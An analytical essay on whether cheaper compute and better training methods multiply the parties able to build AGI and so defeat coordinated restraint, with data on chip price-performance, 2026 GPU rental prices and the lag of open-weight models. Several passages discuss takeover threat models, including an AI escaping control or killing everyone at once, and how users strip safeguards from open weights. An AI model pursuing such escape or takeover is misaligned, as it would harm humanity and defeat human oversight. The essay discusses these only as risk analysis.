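# Falling compute costs, the number of parties able to build AGI, and the failure to coordinate on restraint

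## What is the argument that cheaper compute makes restraint fail?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build one, and some researchers believe a badly made one could kill most or all of humanity. If they are right, the builders have a reason to hold back together. According to a long-standing argument, they could do so only for a while, because compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, keeps getting cheaper. As it does, more parties can afford to try to build AGI, and all of them would have to hold back.

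The best-known short version of the argument is point 4 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in June 2022. He wrote that people can't just decide against building AGI, because GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If every powerful actor refrained, that would only delay the deadline, because weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power would become able to do it in turn. He allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

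He does not explain how he arrived at the two years or the five actors, but both can be checked against how long developers have since taken to catch up with the leader. He uses the point to set a time limit on alignment, the work of getting an AI to do what its makers intend. Two points later in the list, he concludes that whoever first has a controllable AGI must use it to stop everyone else from building an uncontrollable one, though one can accept the time limit without accepting that remedy.

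### What it takes to build a model

Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, in which thousands of chips process an enormous body of text and other data and adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its predictions. The chips are mostly GPUs, originally designed for graphics, and TPUs, Google's equivalent, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes. Researchers measure the computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes FLOP, a quantity of computation, from FLOPS, or FLOP per second, which is a speed. A machine running at one petaFLOPS (10^15 operations per second) performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day.

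*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small training run that took about 250,000 GPU hours, nearly all of them in the main training phase, and cost roughly €500,000 at €2 per GPU hour. The chips ran at only 21% of their peak speed during that phase, and the whole run used about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the international expert report summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is nearly 1,800 times as much compute, and it would cost almost €900 million on the same chips at the same price and speed. Many organizations can afford €500,000 but very few can afford €900 million, so the number able to do the largest runs depends heavily on how quickly the price of such a run falls to that of the small one.

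California law sets a compute threshold at the same 10^26 operations. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than that many operations, including later fine-tuning. The legislators seem to have recognized the threshold's weakness, because they wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day also pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

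FLOP measure what goes into a model. A common measure of what comes out is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the main phase of a run, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the loss is its average error. Another name for it is log-perplexity:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported models' average −log *p* on the company's own code, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If those are natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model, which looks like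 a small change compared with the gain in ability.

However, two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on this measure despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. The cost of a given capability is therefore harder to measure than it sounds.

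Some developers also release open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever downloads them avoids the cost of training the model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove the safeguards, and reports a British government estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

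### A world with very many builders

Two years before Yudkowsky's list, Asya Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, had described a more extreme case. Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, imagined that a very large number of people become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She named conditions that would make this particularly likely:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
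- Software holds progress back more than compute does. The missing piece is then an idea, and ideas travel.
- The compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be the more straightforward extension of existing techniques.
- Organizations are bad at keeping software secret for long, whether because their security is poor or because somebody is prepared to use extortion to get at it.

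She added a variant in which safe AGI comes first but doesn't give its owners enough of an advantage to defend against the unsafe systems that soon follow.

Bergal's evidence was the state of machine learning in 2020. Large organizations did most of the work at the frontier, but small teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers published freely, and a laboratory that stopped publishing risked losing recruits. The point about publishing is now dated, since *The Dangers of AGI* (2026) describes leading laboratories that still have a "secret sauce" and a solid lead, although competitors have spent billions trying to catch up. The essay nonetheless shares Bergal's concern if AGI is slow to arrive. It argues that governments need to regulate only a handful of entities if AGI comes soon, but that with more time, more countries will join the negotiations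 and want a share. In 10 to 20 years, according to the essay, anyone with a small stock of GPUs could train the equivalent of a leading 2026 model.

The general worry is older than Bergal's post, whose title borrows from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). That paper proposes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing small groups and solving global problems. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, and a few of the millions of people able to do it would want to.

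A reader in the discussion under Bergal's post made what seems to me-too obvious an objection to ignore.

On this view, a couple of people will be able to build AGI before many can, and one of them probably will, after which things get much better or much worse very quickly. A world with many builders never has time to form. The same reader allowed two exceptions. One is a large hardware overhang, meaning that far more compute already exists than a powerful system needs, combined with poor secrecy. The other is a ban on AGI research that succeeds for some time. The second exception implies that partly successful restraint is one of the likelier routes to a world with many builders, because compute costs keep falling while the leaders wait.

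### The premises

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. The cost of a fixed capability falls. Chips deliver more computing speed per dollar (price-performance), and better methods need less compute for the same result (algorithmic efficiency).
2. So the number of capable parties rises, a capable party being any company, state or group that could build a given dangerous system if it chose to.
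3. One defector is enough for the harm.
4. The chance that all of them refrain falls as their number rises.
5. A stock of unused capacity can make the rise in numbers sudden.

If all five hold, an agreement among today's leaders buys time and then fails.

Falling compute costs do not necessarily increase the number of parties able to build AGI, because a group that can afford the chips may still lack the staff or the methods. Cheaper compute also lets the leaders go further on the same budget, so they may have defenses against a dangerous level of AI by the time a latecomer reaches it. Bergal's variant of the argument covers the case where those defenses fall short. Delay can also be useful. Bostrom thinks that even if every bad technology will eventually arrive, a delay helps when it lets protective technology arrive first.

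### Holding back from what?

A party can refrain from training a dangerous system, deploying it, or publishing either the system or the method behind it. Different people have to cooperate in each case.

Restraint in training involves only the few organizations that can pay for and staff a frontier run. Under OpenAI's November proposal, for example, developers would commit to stop training at an agreed limit, based partly on log-perplexity, until they can better understand and monitor their models.

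Restraint in deployment involves everyone who has a copy of the weights. That means the developer and any successful thief if the model is closed, or anyone with the hardware to run it if the model is open. Running a model takes far less compute than training it. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and it covers a developer's internal use separately. Yudkowsky argues that the danger begins when a sufficiently capable system runs at all, so for his argument internal use counts as deployment too.

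Restraint on publication involves the largest and vaguest group, every researcher who knows the method or could work it out. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with the physicist Leo Szilard, who in the 1930s tried to persuade colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions. In Bostrom's imagined world where nuclear bombs are easy to make, few colleagues would listen if Szilard gave no reason, but explaining himself would spread the secret. A single developer that publishes its weights also undoes restraint on deployment, because anyone with adequate hardware could then deploy the model.

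### Could one deployment be enough?

The claims about falling compute costs, the rising number of parties able to build AGI, and sudden jumps do not depend on what an AGI could do to the world. The claim that one defector is enough assumes that a single deployment could be catastrophic. The shrinking chance of unanimous restraint is alarming only if safety requires unanimity, which rests on the same assumption.

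Yudkowsky holds the strongest form of the belief. He expects that losing a conflict with a very capable system could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the machine rebels. He worries that an obedient system could help a doomsday cult design a virus, and more generally that it could provide a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. The number of people with access to such a technology therefore matters to him. He thinks a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using the weapons, but a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors could not.

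Others reject or weaken the belief. AI Impacts published the objection that an AI which killed everyone at once, in a society like the present one, would likely doom itself too. That gives a careful AI a reason to wait but does little to stop a careless one. *The Bullseye Framework* predicts that AGI will be flawed, especially at things its makers never meant it to do, such as conquering the planet. A fairly persuasive reply to that essay is that companies will want AI that plans strategy, handles cybersecurity and runs large organizations, and that those skills overlap heavily with taking control. Another reader of Bergal's post expected gradual progress, with one $10 billion AGI surrounded by a hundred slightly weaker systems at $100 million each and a million weaker ones at $10,000 each. Together, the lesser systems would outweigh the best one, so no single newcomer could do so much. Nielsen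 thinks the best skeptical reply is that institutions will adapt, for instance by controlling the equipment for making viruses, but he doubts they can adapt fast enough.

Part of the argument holds even if each rogue AGI would do only bounded damage. Bostrom compares two technologies that each take a five-person team a year of work. If the product is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years. But he also notes that limited attacks can add up to devastation when they are easy enough for hundreds of people to carry out. So the number of parties able to build AGI would still matter if each one did bounded damage, though in that case an agreement that nearly everyone keeps would be worth having.

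## How fast is the cost of a given AI capability falling?

How soon the price of a 10^26 FLOP training run falls from almost €900 million to €500,000 depends on two quantities:

$$\text{cost of a fixed capability} = \text{FLOP needed} \times \text{dollars per FLOP}$$

The two multiply, so if both halve in a year, the cost falls to a quarter.

These falling costs are for a fixed level of capability. Frontier developers put the savings, and a lot of extra money, into larger models, so their training costs rise. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that training compute for frontier language models is growing by a factor of 5 a year and training costs by a factor of 3.5. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year as it did the year before.

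### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI's estimate for chips alone is slightly higher. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the average dollar that companies spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years.

The researchers took each quarter's sales, added up the processing power of all the chips, and divided by what the buyers paid:

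$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i \text{TPP}_i \times \text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i \times \text{units}_i}$$

TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak number of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise a chip's TPP. The researchers covered 24 chips and fitted an exponential trend to the twelve quarterly values. They weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so the result mostly reflects Nvidia's chips.

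Price-performance improved in spurts. Until mid-2024 it rose only 6% a year, because most of the money went to one generation of Nvidia chips, mainly the H100. Then buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell, and price-performance roughly doubled each year. By the last quarter of 2025 the two main Blackwell products gave 1.76 and 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. A forecast based on 2023 alone would have been far too low by 2025, and one based on the latest growth could just as easily be too high, because the series ends near the top of a spurt. Comparing only the first and last quarters of the series gives growth of about 40% a year.

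Older data suggest a slower pace. Epoch AI earlier studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of about 33% a year. For the GPUs that machine learning researchers actually used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. That study weighted every GPU model equally, regardless of sales, so some of the apparent speed-up since may come from the change of method. A comparison of two Nvidia chips released nine years apart supports the newer figure. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016 and does roughly 200 times as much computation, a 37-fold improvement per dollar, which also works out to 49% a year.

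But different builders pay different prices for the same chips. Nvidia's gross margin reached 75% in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*, so its products cost it about a quarter of what customers pay. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only their manufacturing partners. Epoch's data uses that lower cost for their chips, which is partly why Google's TPU v6e appears to be about 2.5 times better value than a GB300. An outside buyer would probably not get it at that price. A group that can't afford to buy thousands of chips rents them by the hour, at a price that depends on demand that month.

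### Rents went up in 2026

GPU rental prices were still falling in 2025. According to TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, the price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, fell from about $3.20 an hour early in the year to $2.80 some months later. Most people in the market expected the older H100 and H200 to get much cheaper as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* uses an index of one-year H100 contracts to describe how that expectation failed.

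Two other trackers showed the same reversal in GPU rental prices. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reported figures from Silicon Data in August, and Asianet Newsable reported figures from Ornn in October.

| Tracker | Chip | Period | Rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | +38% |
| Silicon Data | H100 | January to August 2026 | just under $2 to nearly $3 | about +50% |
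| Silicon Data | B200 | January to August 2026 | just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 | roughly +10–20% |
| Ornn | H100 | January to October 2026 | | +35% |
| Ornn | H200 | January to October 2026 | | +160% |
| Ornn | B200 | January to October 2026 | | +120% |

Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. The trackers roughly agree about the H100 but disagree widely about the B200. Much of that gap seems to come from the starting point. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that Ornn's B200 price was $2.31 in early March, less than half of Silicon Data's figure for the start of the year. Ornn's price then rose to $4.95 by late April. It reached $6.11 on 30 May and fell to $4.22 three weeks later, according to UDN's *輝達B200租賃價格大跌逾30％ 預測市場押注難返5月高點*. The price swings so much that a percentage change between two dates means little.

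Measured prices also depend on whether a tracker records what sellers ask or what renters pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, one index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The two samples differ in other ways, so discounts don't explain the whole gap.

H100 rents also rose in China. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* found that in September the H800 was the only model in its family whose rent kept falling. The same report mentions a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month per server for a three-month H100 rental, well above the going rate, and couldn't find one.

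Supply could not keep up with demand. In April, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) quoted an industry analyst who blamed a lack of electricity, memory and chip manufacturing capacity. The memory shortage could raise purchase prices next. *Back to The Bid*, a post from Akash Network, which sells cloud computing, relays press reports that memory costs will push up the price of Nvidia servers by 15–17% from early 2027. Epoch's series ends in December 2025 and gives most chips a single price for their whole life, so the 49% describes the market before the shortage.

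Better methods may be part of the reason. World Journal's report mentions the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource as it becomes more efficient, because more uses become worth paying for. If this applies to chips, the two factors in the cost formula are not independent, because an improvement that gets more out of each chip-hour also makes the chip-hour more valuable, and the chip's owner can raise the rent.

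Rents did ease in late November. Ornn's B200 price fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, citing The Information. A supplier of AI services said that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30–40% within weeks, and at one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants had come to sell and 23% to buy. Prices then recovered slightly. An 8.8% fall reverses only a small part of a 120% rise, but the drop in multi-year rents could be an early sign of a larger fall.

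The increase didn't affect all customers equally. Those who had signed fixed-price contracts in the previous two years were paying less than the current rate, according to World Journal, and companies that own their chips pay no rent. So mostly newcomers faced the full 2026 price, and the argument about restraint relies on their number growing.

### How much less computing the same result needs

The classic measurement comes from image recognition. By 2019, developers could match the performance of AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, with 44 times less training compute. The compute needed had fallen by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

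Language models seem to have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. To separate progress due to scale from progress due to methods, it fitted an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and date. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain per year. But the 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains from 64-fold down to about 1.5-fold.

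Two other estimates are similar, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists all three together. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 times a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and *The Price of Progress* studied the cost of getting a trained model to answer benchmark questions, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training. Its estimate was 5 to 10 times a year before removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

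Other methods give much higher estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the falling cost of the cheapest run yet to reach each level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, lists published estimates ranging from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year. The review's own estimate is a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but it adds that this answer might change from day to day.

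The range is so wide partly because the data are limited. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and a handful of models can determine the estimated trend. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. At that monthly rate, the gain over a year would be more than 200 million times. The statistical models have a different weakness: they assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given moment. The review's author co-wrote one such model. A critic argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the model's estimate, and the review's author called this criticism potentially devastating.

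### Gains that appear only at large scale

A more basic problem is that an improvement may be worth a lot to a large developer and very little to a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by experiment. For an old method and a new one, they define a function *f(C)* such that the new method needs only

$$\frac{C}{f(C)}$$

Suppose a new algorithm needs *C*/*f* FLOP to match what the old one achieves with *C* FLOP. If *f* is always 10, every training run needs 90% less compute, but if *f* grows with *C*, larger runs save a larger share.

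They removed modern components from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most removals less than doubled the compute needed. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM, the standard language network before 2017, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. The Ho study had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

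Most of the missing gain appears to come from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Both changes help more at larger scale. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target, 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute, and about 77-fold when extrapolated to 2017 compute budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

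The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale, which complicates the claim that a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the Transformer and budgets had kept growing. Each year's models would look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM, but repeating a 2023 model in 2026 would save nothing, because the 2023 model was already a Transformer. Some unknown part of the often-cited threefold yearly gain may be of this kind.

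This can't explain all of the gains. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTM, so applying them to runs of 10^23 means extrapolating by at least five orders of magnitude. They also left out most of what developers have learned about data, and according to the Epoch review, better data probably now accounts for most of the gains. The improvement in data comes partly from careful filtering and partly from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so this saving is available only after somebody has trained the larger model.

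Results have also improved in some cases where compute stayed fixed. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b did substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. The review calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from such comparisons. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard on standardized hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. That is a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps, or very roughly fivefold a year, at a tiny scale where the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues would suggest slow progress. The comparison is a little unfair, because the volunteers tune everything to a single task and also gain time by using the hardware better.

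The speedrun also gives a rough idea of what such progress costs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain in speed took 16 hours of skilled work, costing about $2,500. Much of that time went into ideas that failed, and anyone who copies the published record can skip that work.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The largest models may be exceptions, but a leading developer was releasing models in 2026 that took less compute to train than the largest runs of 2025.

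It seems reasonable to assume that the cost of a fixed AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, though a factor of two or ten would not be surprising.

### The loss record since February 2026

OpenAI's publication in November of its pretraining losses for 13 models raised the possibility that the pace has changed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

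Loss falls when a developer spends more on a run as well as when its methods improve. The plot has dates on its horizontal axis and no compute, so it does not show that the FLOP needed for a fixed capability are now falling seven times faster. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing the research, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

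gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers an unexciting explanation that fits the public facts. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem and released a model that, according to its president, brought two years of research to fruition at once. It then trained several larger models in quick succession. On this account the steep line shows a backlog clearing, and it should flatten once the backlog has gone. That seems the most likely story for much of the jump, but it doesn't exclude real gains in efficiency. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that better compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

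The measurement also has problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for that. The 2024 change can't have caused a bend in 2026, but if the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, the loss per token goes up, which would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the contrast with later progress. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

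Progress in the slow period, when GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, was slow only in pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and gave examples of how reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, can improve capabilities without lowering the loss. According to ITHome's summary of the post, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on the index. Overall progress therefore sped up by less than a factor of seven in 2026, and the loss record is not a good reason to replace the threefold figure with a much larger one.

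### What happens to a $100 million run

If the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold each year and training methods don't improve, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $100 million / 1.49³, or about $30 million, in three years. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the total gain is 1.49³ × 3³, or about 89-fold, and matching the original run's capability will cost about $1.1 million.

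If rents rise 35% in a year, as Ornn found for the H100, the $100 million run would cost $135 million at the end of that year without better methods. With a threefold improvement in methods, it would cost $45 million, compared with $22 million in an ordinary year. All of the decline would then come from better methods. Even in an ordinary year, better methods account for nearly three-quarters of the decline, measured on a logarithmic scale.

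The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Its last column shows how long the cost of the run would take to fall from almost €900 million to €500,000 if chips improve by the usual factor of 1.49 a year.

| Yearly gain from methods | $100 million run after three years | Same, if rents rise 35% in one of the years | Years from €900 million to €500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $30 million | $61 million | 19 |
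| 1.5 times | $9.0 million | $18 million | 9 |
| 2.23 times | $2.7 million | $5.5 million | 6 |
| 3 times | $1.1 million | $2.3 million | 5 |
| 10 times | $30,000 | $61,000 | 3 |

The Epoch review derives the 2.23 figure from Gundlach and colleagues' results for runs of about 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's estimate of 60 times a year would bring the $100 million run down to about $140 in three years, which is hard to believe for a model trained from scratch. These calculations also cover only the final run. They leave out the costs of salaries, failed experiments and data collection, which don't necessarily fall at the same rate.

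One bad year for rents doubles the final price in every row. At a threefold yearly gain, that is a delay of less than six months. If chips never got cheaper again but methods kept improving at that pace, the cost of the run would still fall from almost €900 million to €500,000 in about seven years.

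## How soon can others match the leader?

In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. A student could now afford to train one, and anyone who still had $1,000 to spend could train a much better one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models both effects to explain how an old capability can spread to almost everyone while the richest developer stays as far ahead as before.

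### The access effect and the performance effect

The model follows a developer's money through two conversions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b*, at a rate that depends on the price-performance of hardware. The compute then yields a performance *p*, at a rate that depends on algorithmic efficiency:

$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)$$

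The combined function *f_c* is compute efficiency, or how much AI performance a given investment in training buys. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as loss on test data. Plotted against investment, performance is a rising curve. Chips and methods both improve, so next year's curve lies above this year's at every budget.

Falling compute costs shift the curve that relates spending to performance. A given level of performance then takes less money to reach, so more parties can reach it, which is the access effect. The same budget also buys higher performance, and this performance effect benefits the leader too. Both effects come from the same shift, so one can't occur without the other.

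Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. A model gains "capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first, none of the three can afford to train such a model. The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then, the large investor can train models that perform well above that level.

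They drew the curves without numbers, but the rates of cost decline supply some. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and methods threefold, a training dollar buys about 4.5 times as much each year, and

$$\text{years until a follower catches up} = \frac{\ln(\text{leader's budget} / \text{follower's budget})}{\ln(\text{yearly gain in compute efficiency})}$$

If the leader reaches X with a $1 billion run, a company with $50 million gets there two years later, and a hobbyist with $10,000 nearly eight years later. The lag doesn't depend on the date, so a company two years behind the frontier in 2026 would also be two years behind in 2036, however cheap X has become by then. The lag shrinks only if efficiency gains speed up or the budgets move closer together.

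### Complications

Pilz and colleagues relax three assumptions of the simple version: that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that each party uses only models it trains itself.

The largest training budgets have grown quickly. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. If the leader's spending keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, as frontier training costs recently have, while the smaller company's stays at $50 million, the smaller company will have to wait two years to match this year's frontier models and 2.8 years to match next year's.

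Leaders also keep their best methods to themselves. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. Some large developers also design their own chips, so they may get more compute per dollar than everyone else. These advantages matter more now than they did in 2023. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A newcomer who could pay only for the final run would not know how to set it up.

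Performance ceilings help others catch up with the leader. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left a leader little room to improve. The access effect continues after the leader reaches a ceiling, so others can close the gap. Diminishing returns can have a similar effect without a hard limit. It is unclear whether general AI systems have a ceiling near the level of performance that people worry about.

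### Danger at a fixed level, or ahead of the defenses

The implications for restraint depend on the kind of danger. If any model past a certain level of capability would escape human control, the access effect is decisive, however far ahead the leader is when the last follower reaches that level. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in a shorter version of their paper, consider leaders who correctly judge a model to be uncontrollable and don't deploy it. The ability to build one would still spread, which greatly raises the risk that someone eventually does. Yudkowsky makes this kind of argument.

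Other capabilities are dangerous only while they exceed everyone's defenses. If the leader's model finds and closes security holes a year before anyone else's model can exploit them, the latecomer's model does little harm. Safety then depends on the size of the lead, which the performance effect keeps renewing.

However, a better model doesn't guarantee a better defense. In October 2026, researchers gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already found the holes, but users were exposed until the update reached them. The problem may be worse in biology. As Pilz and colleagues note, even a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent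 that a somewhat weaker model designed. Some biological tools also take so little compute to train that a large budget gives no head start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total.

A lead also shrinks when the leader slows down to be careful. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be and getting no clear answer from any of them.

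### How many months behind?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and the best model of April 2026 scores 159. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. A separate analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers could not see.

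| Followers compared with the frontier | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, general index | October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open weights, general index | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open weights, public benchmarks | undated | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open weights, private benchmarks | undated | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
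| Open weights, cyber capabilities | August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Open weights, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open weights, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Models that fit on a consumer GPU | August 2025 | a year or less | Epoch AI |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the headline figure of four months slightly understates the lag. Developers can train a model for a public test deliberately, or the test's questions may end up in the training data by accident. A lag of six to eight months seems a better guess for abilities that developers haven't specifically trained for.

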